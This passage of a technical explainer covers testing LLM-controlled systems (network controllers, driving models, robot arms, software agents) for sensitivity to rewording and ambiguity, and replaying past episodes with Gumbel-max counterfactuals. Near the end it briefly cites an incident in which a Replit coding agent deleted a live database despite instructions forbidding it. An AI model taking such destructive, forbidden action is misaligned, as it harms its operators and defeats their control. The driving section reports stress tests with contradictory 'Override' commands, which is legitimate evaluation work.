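In every row, the system chose proportional fair in 20 of the 40 runs, so the pooled results look identical. In the top row, the wording fully determines the scheduler, and in the middle row it has no effect. In the bottom row, the wording changes how likely each scheduler is to be chosen but doesn't fully determine the choice.

Even if the wording has no effect, ten runs will often split six to four or seven to three by chance. With four wordings and ten runs each, this chance variation adds about 0.05 bits to the between-wordings part on average. To check whether a result could be due to chance, the engineer can shuffle the 40 actions among the wordings many times and count how often the between-wordings part is at least as large as it was in the experiment.

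The problem is worse with fewer runs per wording. Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025) applied a similar split to reworded questions in *Mapping from Meaning*, using variance instead of entropy. Variance suits numerical settings better because it treats 4.9 Mbps as closer to 5 than 50 is. They point out that with *n* runs per wording, chance alone puts about 1/*n* of the variation between wordings. When they ran six rewordings twice each on two versions of Llama 2, between 52.8% and 54.6% of the variation lay between wordings, but chance alone would have given 50%. With two rewordings run six times each, the share was only 25.5% to 38%, but this was stronger evidence that wording mattered because chance would have given 16.7%.

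Hou and colleagues designed their split for clarifications, which add information to a request. If rewordings with the same meaning produce different actions, something has gone wrong, but different actions after clarifications probably mean that the system is working properly and the original request was ambiguous. In the stadium, the engineer could add "by 'cutting off' I mean ending a connection" to one copy of the request and "by 'cutting off' I mean making a phone too slow to use" to another. If the system set different speed limits for the two copies, that would show that the phrase needed explaining.

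Hou and colleagues tested the method on 200 questions, some of which human annotators had marked as ambiguous, using GPT-4 to write the clarifications and GPT-3.5 to answer. When one ambiguous and one clear question were picked at random, the between-clarifications part was higher for the ambiguous one about 72% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The entropy of repeated answers to the original question was higher for the ambiguous one only 55% of the time. With the dataset's own clarifications instead of GPT-4's, the 72% rose to 90%, so the method depends heavily on having the right clarifications.

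Clarifications also help explain variation within a single wording, which isn't always harmless noise. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) points out that an ambiguous prompt can spread the model's probabilities over several plausible interpretations. A five-to-five split within every wording could therefore mean that the LLM's output follows one of two readings of "cutting anyone off" at random each time. If the split disappears once the request defines the phrase, ambiguity was the cause. If the LLM still alternates between schedulers, both may suit the request equally well.

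### What the patterns suggest

Once the engineer has allowed for run-to-run variation, the remaining differences point to particular faults:

| Pattern | Likely fault | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Rewordings lead to different actions | The LLM is reacting to the phrasing, or the request has more than one reading | Sort the wordings by the action they produced, look for the phrase that separates the groups, and ask the operator if both readings are reasonable |
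| A changed detail leaves the action unchanged | The LLM ignored the detail, or the configuration has no field for it | Check that the new value should have made a difference, then put the detail in a sentence of its own and run it again |
| A changed detail alters unrelated fields | The LLM is linking settings that the operator considers separate | Check how often those fields change on identical requests, and whether the equipment really does link them |
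| An omission brings a confident guess | The LLM is filling the gap from its training or its standing instructions | Compare the guess with the written default, and if there isn't one, make the system ask |

These faults are only likely, because each pattern can also occur when the LLM has understood the request. When rewordings produce different actions, the engineer should reread them before concluding that the LLM is at fault, since some supposed rewordings change the meaning of the request. A changed detail may have no effect on the action because another limit already determines it. If the operator raises the permitted traffic per device from 8 to 10 Mbps but a standing instruction caps every device at 6, the correct configuration stays the same. Putting the changed detail in its own sentence tests for the "first-clause capture" described earlier.

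Unrelated fields can easily change by chance. Suppose a configuration has ten fields that the request shouldn't affect, and each differs between two runs of the same request 5% of the time. If the fields vary independently, at least one will differ in about 40% of comparisons (1 − 0.95¹⁰), so an engineer who treats any unexpected change as a fault would find one that often even if the altered detail had no side effects. It's better to compare how often each field changes under the variant with how often it changes when the same request is repeated.

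A confident guess can be hard to recognise because it may be the same every time. If the engineer deletes "in the stadium cell" and the LLM configures the stadium in all ten runs, it may be following a default in its standing instructions, or the stadium may be the first cell in the list it received. Changing the default to another cell would show which. If the LLM then configures the new default cell, the system is working as designed. If it still configures the stadium, it is guessing, and the guess could be wrong when the operator means another cell.

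### What agreement proves

Suppose instead that every rewording gives the same configuration. How much this proves depends on how many rewordings the engineer tried. If a share *p* of all rewordings would change the action, the chance that *n* independently drawn rewordings all leave it unchanged is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest disagreement rate that the result still allows with 95% confidence:

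*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

If 20 rewordings produce no disagreements, the bound is about 14%. With 59 it is about 5%, and reaching 1% takes 299. Dividing 3 by the number of rewordings gives nearly the same answers. A single disagreement in 59 would raise the bound from about 5% to about 8%.

A test with 20 rewordings cannot rule out that the system changes its action for one wording in eight. That risk may be acceptable for a scheduler that the operator can reset in seconds, but not for a command that disconnects people.

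The calculation assumes that the engineer fixed the number of rewordings beforehand and drew them independently from the wordings that the system will receive. Running one rewording 20 times doesn't count as 20 rewordings. A list that an LLM writes in a single reply isn't independent either, because each item depends on those before it. If one LLM wrote all the rewordings, even independently, the bound applies to that LLM's style. Operators in a hurry write fragments and use local names for sites, so a sample of requests from the network's records would give a more relevant bound.

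A system may misread every wording in the same way, so the bound limits how inconsistent the system is but not how often it is wrong. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, shows that consistent answers can be wrong even on factual questions. Four models answered 200 questions ten times each, and Mehta tested accepting an answer only when three runs agreed. This rule improved accuracy by 6 to 14 percentage points but left 38% to 46% of the questions unanswered, and 12% to 13% of the accepted answers were still wrong.

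## What the tests have found in vehicles, robots and software agents

Tests on simulated cars, robot arms and text-based agents have found two opposite faults. Some systems change what they do when only the wording of a request changes, and some do the same thing even when its meaning changes. A single system can have both faults. Most of the published figures are success rates or driving scores, so identifying which fault caused a bad result takes some care.

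### Cars that follow directions

In ICR-Drive, Hamid and colleagues gave their 32 variants per route to two public research systems, LMDrive and BEVDriver. They changed only the text, keeping the simulated route, weather, traffic density and random seed the same. Each system connects its sensors to a language model with about 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

Route completion is the share of the distance that the car covers. The infraction score starts at 1 and falls with each collision or broken traffic rule. Multiplying the two gives the driving score for a route, with 100 as the maximum. In this table of average driving scores, each pair gives the result with variants from templates and then with variants that GPT-4o wrote:

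| System and routes | Original | Reworded | Vague | With typos | Contradictory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMDrive, short | 70.4 | 55.5 / 53.0 | 55.2 / 36.6 | 56.0 / 55.2 | 36.8 / 43.0 |
| BEVDriver, short | 70.2 | 61.2 / 61.3 | 60.4 / 60.6 | 69.7 / 68.2 | 37.7 / 57.4 |
| LMDrive, full | 35.6 | 40.8 / 43.6 | 28.5 / 29.5 | 45.1 / 30.6 | 31.2 / 27.8 |
| BEVDriver, full | 48.9 | 43.3 / 41.3 | 31.3 / 34.3 | 42.8 / 46.2 | 34.7 / 28.9 |

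On the short routes, harmless rewording lowered LMDrive's score by about 15 points and BEVDriver's by about 9. Typos barely affected BEVDriver on these routes, but it was still vulnerable to contradictory commands such as "Override: turn right instead." With the template versions of these commands, both systems lost more than 30 points.

GPT-4o wrote its variants from the same definitions as the templates, but the two sets sometimes produced very different scores. BEVDriver scored 20 points higher on the short routes with GPT-4o's contradictory commands than with the templates', and LMDrive scored 19 points lower with GPT-4o's vague directions. The size of a drop "under ambiguity" therefore depends on the particular sentences used as well as on the driving system.

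Vague directions, which leave out a detail such as which way to turn, reduced route completion more than rewording or typos did. This was true for both systems, on both sets of routes and with both sets of variants, so the result doesn't depend on who wrote the variants. Runs with vague directions mostly ended with the car off its route, while typos more often left it stuck or out of time.

On the full routes, LMDrive's score rose under rewording, and it rose by more than 9 points under the template typos. The misspellings are unlikely to have made the directions clearer to the model. Hamid and colleagues point out that LMDrive already does badly on these routes, often because the surroundings are difficult, and covers only 44% of the distance on average. They suggest that an altered sentence occasionally changes the model's internal representation and, by chance, improves the car's steering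 at a junction.

This could raise an average. Suppose a car finishes four routes out of ten, and a change of wording shifts the timing of its turns enough to give each result a one-in-four chance of reversing. On average, the car would lose one of its four successes and gain 1.5 from its six failures, which would raise its total to 4.5. With the same chance of reversal, a car that finishes eight routes out of ten would lose two and gain 0.5, which would lower its total to 6.5.

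GPT-4o's typos support this reading, since they lowered LMDrive's score on the full routes by 5 points, while the template typos had raised it by 9. Rewording raised the score in both the GPT-4o and template sets. But Hamid and colleagues publish these averages without margins of error, and they claim only that matching the seeds reduces chance variation. Running the original instruction several times would show how much the score varies when the wording stays the same.

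A rise in the infraction score can also be mistaken for safer driving, because a car that has left its route can't run the red lights further along it. Under the template rewordings, BEVDriver's score on the full routes rose from 0.820 to 0.957, but the car covered 45% of the distance instead of 60%. With GPT-4o's vague directions, the score reached 0.985 and the car covered just 35%.

The shorter distance may not explain the whole rise. If penalties built up evenly along a route, covering 45% of it instead of 60% would raise the score only to about 0.86. The car may also have missed more dangerous stretches, such as busy junctions late in the route. Hamid and colleagues report that failure to complete the route was the dominant problem on the full routes, and they recommend route completion and the worst drop in driving score as the main measures of robustness to instructions.

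LMDrive's scores don't show whether the car obeyed GPT-4o's contradictory commands. With those commands, its driving score on the short routes fell by 27 points while its infraction score rose slightly. Hamid and colleagues conclude from this that the car avoided the contradictory manoeuvres but lost the ability to finish the route. However, turning right when the route goes left breaks no traffic rule, so the infraction score would look the same if the car had obeyed. A record of which way it turned at each junction would show whether it did.

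### Robots that carry on with the old task

A robot can also do well on a test without using the instruction. Fang, Feng and colleagues studied this in *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) with LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tasks for robot arms. Engineers train a vision-language-action model on demonstrations of these tasks and test it on the same tasks. Each scene usually has only a few demonstrated tasks, so the camera image alone can reveal what the robot should do.

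To see how much the image reveals, Fang and colleagues removed the instruction altogether. They then built LIBERO-CF, which has 50 new instructions for familiar scene layouts. A new instruction might name an object that had only ever been part of the background, or one that the model hadn't seen in its LIBERO training. The robot could physically carry out every one of the new tasks. The results for three models, as percentages of attempts, were:

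| Model | Standard tasks | Standard tasks, no instruction | New task completed | Old task completed instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 69.1 | 0.4 | 78.6 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 18.5 | 9.6 | 45.0 |
| π0.5 | 96.9 | 51.7 | 13.2 | 60.9 |

When controlled by Physical Intelligence's π0.5, the robot was more than four times as likely to complete the task from its training as the one in the instruction. The model's score of 96.9% on the standard tasks does not reveal this fault, because in those tasks the instruction always matches what the scene suggests. A rewording test would also miss it, since a robot that ignores the instruction would behave the same way however the instruction was worded.

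π0 shows why deleting the instruction isn't enough. It mostly failed without one, which might suggest that it relies on the words. Yet when the instruction named a new task, it completed the old one 45% of the time. A blank instruction is an unusual input and may simply disrupt the model. An engineer who wants to know whether a system follows requests has to give it a different request.

The robots may also have failed because they lacked the skill for the new task. To check this, Fang and colleagues removed the old task's object from the scene and repeated the new instructions. π0.5's success on the tasks with background objects rose from 24.4% to 54.4%, so it had been able to do many of the tasks it failed, and the familiar object had diverted it from them. It still failed almost half the time without that object, and lack of skill probably explains many of those failures.

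The models don't always ignore language. In one LIBERO suite, all ten tasks share the same scene, so during training only the instruction showed which task to do. There, π0.5 succeeded 98.0% of the time with the instruction and 10.2% without it, about the rate a robot would achieve by always doing the same task.

### Amplifying the instruction

Fang and colleagues' remedy, counterfactual action guidance, computes each movement twice, once with the instruction and once without. If *a*₁ is the movement with the instruction and *a*₀ the movement without it, the robot carries out

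*a* = *a*₀ + ω(*a*₁ − *a*₀).

The difference *a*₁ − *a*₀ is the instruction's effect on the movement, and ω sets how strongly to apply it. Setting ω to 1 gives the model's ordinary behaviour. Suppose the gripper would move 10 centimetres to the left, towards the familiar object, without an instruction. An instruction to pick up something on the right reduces this to 6 centimetres. The instruction shifts the movement by 4 centimetres, which isn't enough to change its direction. With ω at 3, the shift becomes 12 centimetres and the gripper moves 2 centimetres to the right.

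Fang and colleagues used 1.5 for the two π models and 3 for OpenVLA-OFT, which depends more on the image. Higher values made the robots follow the instruction more but handle objects less accurately. The movement without an instruction can come from the same model with its text input removed, or from a separate model that Fang and colleagues trained only on images and movements.

The separate model worked better. With it, π0.5's success on the new tasks rose from 13.2% to 21.7%, and the share of attempts in which it completed the old task fell from 60.9% to 36.2%. Removing the text from the same model gave 16.8% and 43.5%. So the remedy prevented far more wrong actions than it produced right ones. The difference was extreme for OpenVLA-OFT, which completed the old task in 41.0% of attempts, down from 78.6%, but succeeded on the new tasks in only 2.1%. An operator may well prefer a robot that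 fails to one that does a different task, though a robot that stops halfway can also cause trouble.

On a real arm, success with π0.5 rose by an average of 17.2 percentage points. The team had given the robot 20 demonstrations of one task per scene and at most one of each alternative, and ran ten trials per instruction. In one scene, three identical cups stood in a row, and most of the training was on the middle one. When the instruction named the left or right cup, the unaided robot reached for the correct one in only two or three of ten trials.

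More demonstrations helped about as much as the remedy. On four of the alternative tasks, the unaided robot succeeded in 8 of 40 trials after one demonstration of each. The remedy raised this to 20, a second demonstration alone raised it to 22, and the two together raised it to 30. These counts are small, but they suggest that a team with time to record a few more examples should do so before adding the remedy's second model, which nearly doubles the memory needed and raises the time per batch of movements from 80 to 133 milliseconds.

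Amplification also can't correct a misreading. If the model takes "left" to mean the robot's left when the operator means their own, a larger ω steers the gripper more strongly toward the wrong cup. The subtraction is still useful for diagnosing other systems. For example, an engineer could compare the base-station LLM's configuration for the stadium request with its configuration for a neutral request, such as "configure this cell". Any setting that is the same in both may not have been influenced by the operator's words.

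### Agents that pass over the right object

Object names cause a different problem. Kim and colleagues tested 15 agents on ALFWorld-Para, their set of household variants. Five were general models of 7 to 24 billion parameters. Eight were smaller models trained on these household tasks by reinforcement learning (trial and error), and the other two were the same small models without that training.

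All 15 models did worse on the reworded instructions, with success rates falling by 21% to 52% relative to their original levels. GiGPO-7B, the best performer on the original instructions, fell from 95.8% to 61.8%. Practice had given it a lead of almost 14 percentage points over Qwen3-14B, a general model twice its size, but that lead shrank to less than 2 points on the reworded instructions.

Nearly all of GiGPO-7B's loss came from synonyms for objects. It succeeded 89.2% of the time when the object words stayed the same and the rest of the sentence could vary. Adding a description, as in "hardcover book", lowered its success rate only to 86.8%, but replacing the word, as in "novel" for "book", lowered it to 12.1%. The success rate of the largest general model, Mistral Small 3, fell less with synonyms, from 76.5% to 44.2%, but the two smallest general models succeeded less than 6% of the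 time.

A direct quiz showed that practice had not erased the synonyms from GiGPO-7B. Kim and colleagues gave each model all 82 object labels in the household and asked which one a given synonym referred to. The 7-billion-parameter models chose correctly nearly 80% of the time, compared with 1.2% for guessing, and practice made almost no difference. The 1.5-billion-parameter models chose correctly about half the time.

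The agents often found the right object but did not pick it up. Kim and colleagues measured how often an agent picked up the target at the steps when it was in view. Agents that had practised did so over 90% of the time with the original label and between 20% and 56% of the time with a synonym.

The quiz lists every object, which makes it easier than the task in one important way. In the household, an agent looking for a novel may see a book on a shelf before it has opened a drawer that could contain something labelled "novel", so it is sometimes right to wait. When Kim and colleagues had a program immediately replace each noun with the closest label seen so far, GiGPO-7B did better on synonyms, but its success with unchanged object words dropped from 89.2% to 62.5%. The program had often replaced a correct word before the agent had found the object.

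Their own remedy, BINDIntent, waits until a better match has become unlikely. It measures how close in meaning the instruction's noun is to each label seen so far. From these distances it estimates *p*, the probability that an unseen object would be a worse match than the best one found. If *k* places remain unopened, the probability that the best match will survive is taken to be

*P* = *p*ᵏ.

With *p* at 0.95, this is about 0.60 when ten places remain and 0.90 when two remain. As *P* rises, the program becomes more likely to replace "novel" with "book" in the instruction. The calculation treats each place as one independent chance, which is crude because a drawer may hold several objects or none, but it takes only about 0.4 milliseconds per step.

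The substitution raised GiGPO-7B's success with synonyms from 12.1% to 57.6%, and its overall success from 61.8% to 77.4%, without changing the model. This is good evidence that the agent could still do many of the tasks once the instruction used the household's own label. However, the substitution lowered the success of the general models with 14 billion parameters or more by about 3 to 4 points on instructions whose object words had not changed.

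The pattern also appeared in a second simulated environment, ScienceWorld, with four 7-billion-parameter agents. Their average score was 50.9 on the original instructions, between 50.4 and 52.2 when the wording changed but the object names did not, and 29.9 when synonyms replaced the object names. Some of the synonyms are very rare, such as "range eye" for a stove burner, but in the quiz the larger models persistently failed on only a few of these, too few to explain the drop.

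The LIBERO-Para results for robot arms, described earlier, follow the same pattern: changes to object words caused most of OpenVLA-OFT's drop in performance. LIBERO-Para and ALFWorld-Para share a lead researcher and a scheme for writing variants, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two unconnected groups would be.

OpenVLA-OFT succeeds 69% of the time with no instruction, but that average combines very different results. Without an instruction, it succeeded on 98.2% of the tasks in one suite but only 10.0% in the suite where the scene never changes. Rewording can greatly reduce success where the robot needs the instruction to identify the task, and an engineer who tests only scenes that reveal the task will see very little of this effect.

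A network controller usually has a complete list of its cells, so its situation is closer to that of the models in the quiz. If an operator writes "the football ground" and the list contains "Stadium North", the LLM can compare the phrase with every label before acting. The household results are still a reason to test local names separately. A controller fine-tuned on requests with official labels could fail on requests with other names, even if it can match those names to the labels when asked.

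### Whether larger models do better

None of these systems uses a frontier model, one of the most capable models available at the time. Rabanser and colleagues tested frontier models as software agents. Their 15 models include GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which came out in April and May 2026. They instructed GPT-4o to write five variants of each task as if typing in a hurry, with abbreviations, fragments and typos, while preserving all the information.

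The agents were given 165 questions from GAIA, a test of general-purpose assistants, and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. The GAIA questions require work such as searching the web, reading files and running code. In the τ-bench tasks, a program plays the customer and the agent changes bookings or issues refunds. In the reworded runs, the simulated customer used the same informal style throughout the conversation.

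Most frontier models lost little accuracy when the airline tasks were reworded, but several models lost a lot on GAIA. The newest models were modestly better than older ones. Models differed more in their sensitivity to wording than in their sensitivity to failing tools or altered data formats, which most handled almost perfectly. Sensitivity to wording therefore persists in large models, at least on open-ended work.

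Rabanser and colleagues attribute the difference between the two sets to how much freedom the agent has. An airline system allows only a few valid actions, so most readings of a request lead to the same one. On the open web, a slightly different reading can start a different search, and later steps build on that search. The airline agent can also ask the customer questions or confirm a change before making it, whereas nobody answers questions in GAIA. The study wasn't designed to separate these explanations, but the second would matter a lot for a controller that can consult its operator.

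The method may understate the effect of wording. One GAIA example asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A reworded version mentions France and asks about Paris, so the agent can skip the first two steps. Rabanser and colleagues also cap their robustness score at 1, so a model that does better on the reworded tasks counts as unaffected. LMDrive would have scored 1 despite its gain from typos.

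The airline set is also small, with each task making up almost 4% of it. The instructions to GPT-4o focused on typing habits rather than synonyms for objects, which hurt performance most in the household tests, so the results can't show whether a frontier agent would overlook the book when asked for a novel. In ALFWorld-Para, the general models with at least 14 billion parameters handled synonyms better than the specialised ones, but even the 24-billion-parameter model's performance dropped a lot.

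For many operators, the most important instruction is a prohibition. Rabanser and colleagues cite an incident in which a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. They argue that testing the prohibition in other words and contexts would have shown whether the agent would obey it. That is plausible, but they didn't run the test on that agent, and if an agent ignores a prohibition as originally worded, a test can reveal the problem without rewording it.

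There is less evidence on what frontier agents do when a request leaves something out. Rabanser and colleagues removed 24 of the 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in them, including ambiguous specifications. This makes the scores more trustworthy, but it also removes requests that an agent might reasonably have questioned. In the earlier study of changing requests, the simulated users eventually supplied every detail, so the drop in accuracy of GPT 5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro doesn't measure how often such a model would notice a missing detail and ask for it before acting.

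## How a past episode is replayed under a different request

The tests described so far show how a system tends to respond to a kind of wording. After a bad evening in the stadium, an operator may want to know whether that particular evening would have gone better if the request had ended "even if that means cutting some people off".

Sending the variant the next evening wouldn't answer this. The crowd would be different, the neighbouring mast might be working again, and the LLM would draw new random numbers, so any of these could explain better service. Repeating the variant over a whole season would show how it does on an average evening, which helps in choosing a wording for the future. But masts rarely fail, so the average reveals little about the evening when one did.

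*Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) uses the computer scientist Judea Pearl's three levels of causal question to explain the difference between rerunning a system and replaying a past episode. An engineer who notices that requests containing the word "priority" tend to go with good service has found an association. Changing the request and running the system again is an intervention, which produces a new episode unconnected with the old one. The operator's question is a counterfactual because it asks how a past episode would have turned out with one change, and answering it requires replaying that episode.

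### The causal model and its five steps

To replay an episode, an engineer has to separate the effect of the request from the effects of chance and circumstance. Farzaneh and colleagues do this with a structural causal model, a set of equations that gives each quantity as a fixed function of its causes and a noise term. For an episode with request *X*, action *A*, measurements *Z* and report *Y*, the equations are

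*A* = *f*(*X*, *U*₁), *Z* = *g*(*A*, *U*₂), *Y* = *h*(*X*, *A*, *Z*, *U*₃).

*U*₁ and *U*₃ contain the LLM's random draws when it writes the configuration and the report. *U*₂ contains everything other than the configuration that affected the measurements, such as fading signals, bursts of traffic and, in the stadium, the failed mast. With all three noise terms fixed, each request leads to exactly one configuration, one set of measurements and one report. The replay then has five steps:

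1. The operator or an engineer edits the request, replacing *X* with a variant *X*′.
2. The system recovers the noise. It has kept *U*₁ and *U*₃ from the original run, and it estimates *U*₂ from the configuration and the measurements.
3. The LLM receives *X*′ and writes a new configuration *A*′, using the old *U*₁.
4. The digital twin runs *A*′ with the estimated *U*₂ and returns new measurements *Z*′.
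5. The LLM receives *X*′, *A*′ and *Z*′ and writes a new report, using the old *U*₃.

The functions *f* and *h* are the actual LLM, so step 3 can be exact. But *g* is the digital twin, which only approximates the network, and nobody observes *U*₂ directly. Most of the error therefore comes from estimating *U*₂ and simulating the network, and it affects the report in step 5.

The model also assumes that the noise is independent of the request, which isn't always true. An operator may ask for smooth video calls because the match has sold out, so such requests arrive on evenings with more traffic than usual. An estimate of *U*₂ that starts from an average evening will then be somewhat off, although detailed measurements can correct much of the error.

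Deciding which circumstances to hold fixed can also be hard. If the variant had cut some spectators off, they might have redialled or switched to the club's Wi-Fi, which would have changed the traffic. A twin that reuses the original evening's traffic leaves this reaction out.

### Replaying the LLM's choice

To replay the action, the system must choose tokens in a way that keeps the randomness separate from the LLM's probabilities. Farzaneh and colleagues use Gumbel-max sampling. The LLM computes a probability for every token as usual. The program then draws a separate random number for each token from the Gumbel distribution, adds it to the logarithm of that token's probability, and picks the token with the largest total. To produce each Gumbel number, the program can take a random number *u* between 0 and 1 and calculate −log(−log *u*).

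Sampling with Gumbel noise selects each token with exactly the probability the LLM gives it. Switching to this method doesn't change how the LLM behaves over many runs, but it lets the program reuse the noise with different probabilities.

Suppose the LLM has to choose between proportional fair, round robin and a third scheduler, and each name is a single token:

| Scheduler | Noise | Probability, original request | Total | Probability, variant | Total |
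|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional fair | 0.2 | 0.60 | −0.31 | 0.80 | −0.02 |
| Round robin | 1.1 | 0.30 | −0.10 | 0.15 | −0.80 |
| Third scheduler | −0.4 | 0.10 | −2.70 | 0.05 | −3.40 |

Under the original request, proportional fair scores log 0.6 + 0.2 = −0.51 + 0.2 = −0.31. Round robin scores −0.10 and is chosen, although proportional fair was twice as probable, because round robin happened to get a large random number. With the variant's probabilities and the same random numbers, proportional fair is chosen instead. Only the request has changed, so the new wording caused the switch.

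A re-run couldn't establish this, because even with the original request, a fresh run would choose proportional fair 60% of the time, so a switch to it might be due to chance. With the variant, about one run in seven would choose round robin again, which would make the new wording look as if it had no effect.

Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, proved that such a replay can switch only towards an option that has gained ground. They call this counterfactual stability. Suppose option *i* won originally, with probability *p*ᵢ and noise *g*ᵢ, and option *j* wins the replay, where the probabilities are *p*′ᵢ and *p*′ⱼ. Then

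log *p*ᵢ + *g*ᵢ > log *p*ⱼ + *g*ⱼ and log *p*′ⱼ + *g*ⱼ > log *p*′ᵢ + *g*ᵢ.

Adding the two inequalities cancels the noise and leaves *p*′ⱼ/*p*ⱼ > *p*′ᵢ/*p*ᵢ, so *j*'s probability must have grown by a larger factor than *i*'s. In the example, proportional fair's probability grew by a third while round robin's halved, so a switch was possible. The third scheduler's probability also halved, so it couldn't have overtaken round robin whatever the noise.

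### How far the replayed text stays on track

Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues tested this kind of replay on ordinary text in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024). They had Llama 3 8B and Ministral 8B answer 2,000 questions, replaced one token in each answer, and regenerated everything after it. The new text stayed closer to the original when they reused the original noise than when they used fresh noise. To recreate the noise when they need it, they save the internal state of the random-number generator, which is only a few integers per step. Saving the noise itself would take one number for every token in the vocabulary at every step.

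Many LLM systems choose only from a shortlist of the most probable tokens, which removes the stability guarantee. A token with a large random number may have been left off the shortlist in the original run. When a variant of the request puts it on the shortlist, it can be chosen even if its probability has barely changed. In the tests, replays with shortlists still stayed closer to the original text than re-runs did.

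Replays can reveal effects that comparisons between groups miss. Chatzi and colleagues asked Llama 3 8B to invent census records and got 114 usable fictional people. The men and women had the same median income. The researchers then changed each person's sex and replayed the rest of the record. Most men's incomes stayed the same or fell when they were changed to women, and most women's stayed the same or rose when they were changed to men. An engineer could look for such effects in a controller by changing one phrase in many past requests and replaying them.

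However, the resemblance fades over a long text. In one example, Llama 3 8B wrote a story about Captain Lyra, and Chatzi and colleagues replayed it with the name changed to Maeve. The opening stayed the same word for word. Lyra then finds treasure that vanishes and is left alone with her regrets, while Maeve wishes for her lost love and gets him back. Changing the name slightly altered the probabilities, one token came out differently, and the model generated every later token from a different text.

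The program also stores noise by position in the output. If the replay includes one extra token, all the noise after it applies to different words than in the original run. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) warns that token-level replays of agents can be biased or meaningless because a token's meaning depends on its context, and proposes reasoning about higher-level features of the action instead. This problem should be smaller for a short JSON configuration with its fields in a fixed order than for a story, but it would probably be larger if the LLM writes pages of reasoning before the configuration.

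### Noise that nobody stored

If the system didn't store its noise, an engineer can still work out what the noise might have been. Ravfogel and colleagues do this with hindsight Gumbel sampling. At each position in the original text, the program draws a plausible total (log-probability plus noise) for the chosen token, then draws totals for all the other tokens that don't exceed it. Subtracting the log-probabilities from the totals gives noise values that would have produced the same text.

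In the scheduler example, knowing only that round robin won gives less information than the stored noise does, because many noise values are consistent with that win. Repeating the procedure and replaying the variant each time would give proportional fair in half the replays and round robin in the other half. These proportions still differ from the 80%, 15% and 5% of a re-run, because round robin's win is evidence that its noise was high.

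Ravfogel and colleagues kept the text's opening fixed and changed the model. They edited GPT2-XL, an older model, so that it placed the Louvre in Rome. They then replayed sentences the unedited model had written about the museum in Paris. The city changed as intended, but other details changed too. In one sentence, the museum's founding moved from 1308 to 1108, and its founder became a pope. A network operator could use the same method before a software update to see how the new model would have handled last month's requests.

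### Several answers fit the same probabilities

The main theoretical objection to these replays is that an LLM's probabilities determine only how often each choice comes up, not what the LLM would have done under a different request, because different sampling programs can produce the same frequencies in different ways.

For example, a program can draw a number between 0 and 1 and divide that interval among the schedulers according to their probabilities. If proportional fair comes first, it gets 0 to 0.6, round robin gets 0.6 to 0.9, and the third scheduler gets the rest. Under the variant, the boundaries move to 0.8 and 0.95. A draw of 0.7 therefore selects round robin under the original request and proportional fair under the variant, while a draw of 0.85 selects round robin under both.

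Suppose that round robin won originally and nobody stored the noise. The table gives the chance that each scheduler wins the replay:

| Sampling program | Proportional fair | Round robin | Third scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel-max | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Single number, in the order proportional fair, round robin, third | 67% | 33% | 0% |
| Single number, in the order round robin, third, proportional fair | 33% | 50% | 17% |

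All three programs choose proportional fair 60% of the time with the original request and 80% of the time with the variant, so no number of re-runs could distinguish them. Their replays do differ. The program in the bottom row lacks counterfactual stability because its replay can choose the third scheduler even though that scheduler's probability fell by the same factor as round robin's.

Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that Gumbel noise is a choice, and defend it mainly by its simplicity and by precedent. In 1927 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone modelled human choices by giving each option a score plus random noise. For an LLM, if the noise is independent across options and has to reproduce the usual probabilities, it must be Gumbel noise. But a sampling program doesn't have to work that way. Chatzi and colleagues cite Haugh and Singal's argument that whether stability is appropriate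 depends on the application, and that it can permit some counterfactuals it was meant to exclude.

The objection is much weaker if the system itself used Gumbel-max sampling and stored its noise. The replayed action is then what known code produces from the variant. But if an engineer applies Gumbel-max to the records of a system that sampled in another way, the answer depends partly on the engineer's assumption. Even an exact replay can depend on an arbitrary feature of the sampling program. A switch is weak evidence about the wording if listing the schedulers in a different order would make it disappear.

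The same difficulty affects the environment, whose true mechanism is unknown. Two digital twins may reproduce the network's typical behaviour equally well and still predict different outcomes for a particular evening. Reusing a simulator's random seed doesn't fully solve this. If a variant reduces the devices from eight to six, a simulator that draws all its random numbers from one sequence may change the signals for the remaining six. Using a separate sequence for each device would avoid this.

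### Estimating the circumstances

Replaying an episode requires inferring the circumstances from the configuration and the measurements. The digital twin calculates measurements from the configuration and the circumstances, and there is no formula for reversing that calculation. Farzaneh and colleagues therefore train a small neural network on examples to infer the circumstances, a method called neural posterior estimation.

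They first draw a random configuration, using the same ranges of settings as the requests, and a random value for the noise *U*₂. They then run the twin with both and record the measurements. Because they know the noise value, each run is an example with a known answer. After many runs, they train the neural network to assign as high a probability as possible to the true noise, given the configuration and measurements. The network has three hidden layers of 128 units each, which is tiny by current standards.

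The trained neural network takes the record of a real episode and produces a probability distribution over the possible noise. A distribution suits the problem because different circumstances can leave similar traces. For example, a drop in one phone's throughput might come from a weak signal or from heavier traffic elsewhere in the cell. The program draws one value from the distribution and uses it in the twin. Drawing several values gives several candidate reports, which calibration can turn into a set with a stated error rate.

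Farzaneh and colleagues call the hidden values noise seeds when they describe the training. A raw seed would be hard to estimate, because neighbouring seeds produce unrelated random numbers, so a neural network could learn little about one seed from another. Physical quantities, such as each phone's distance from the mast, would be easier to estimate, and the general model allows for them.

The neural network can only explain an episode using causes that the twin includes. If the stadium's twin has no neighbouring masts, a mast failure will show up as something else, such as unusually heavy traffic from phones already in the cell. The replay may then reproduce the original evening quite well but still predict the wrong outcome for the variant, because a limit on existing users does not affect users arriving from the failed mast.

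### How accurate the replays were

Farzaneh and colleagues compared the replay with the re-run on the "real" network described earlier and with a similar re-run in the digital twin, using 100 test cases from the base-station task. They obtained the correct answer for each case by running the "real" network with the altered request and the original random seed.

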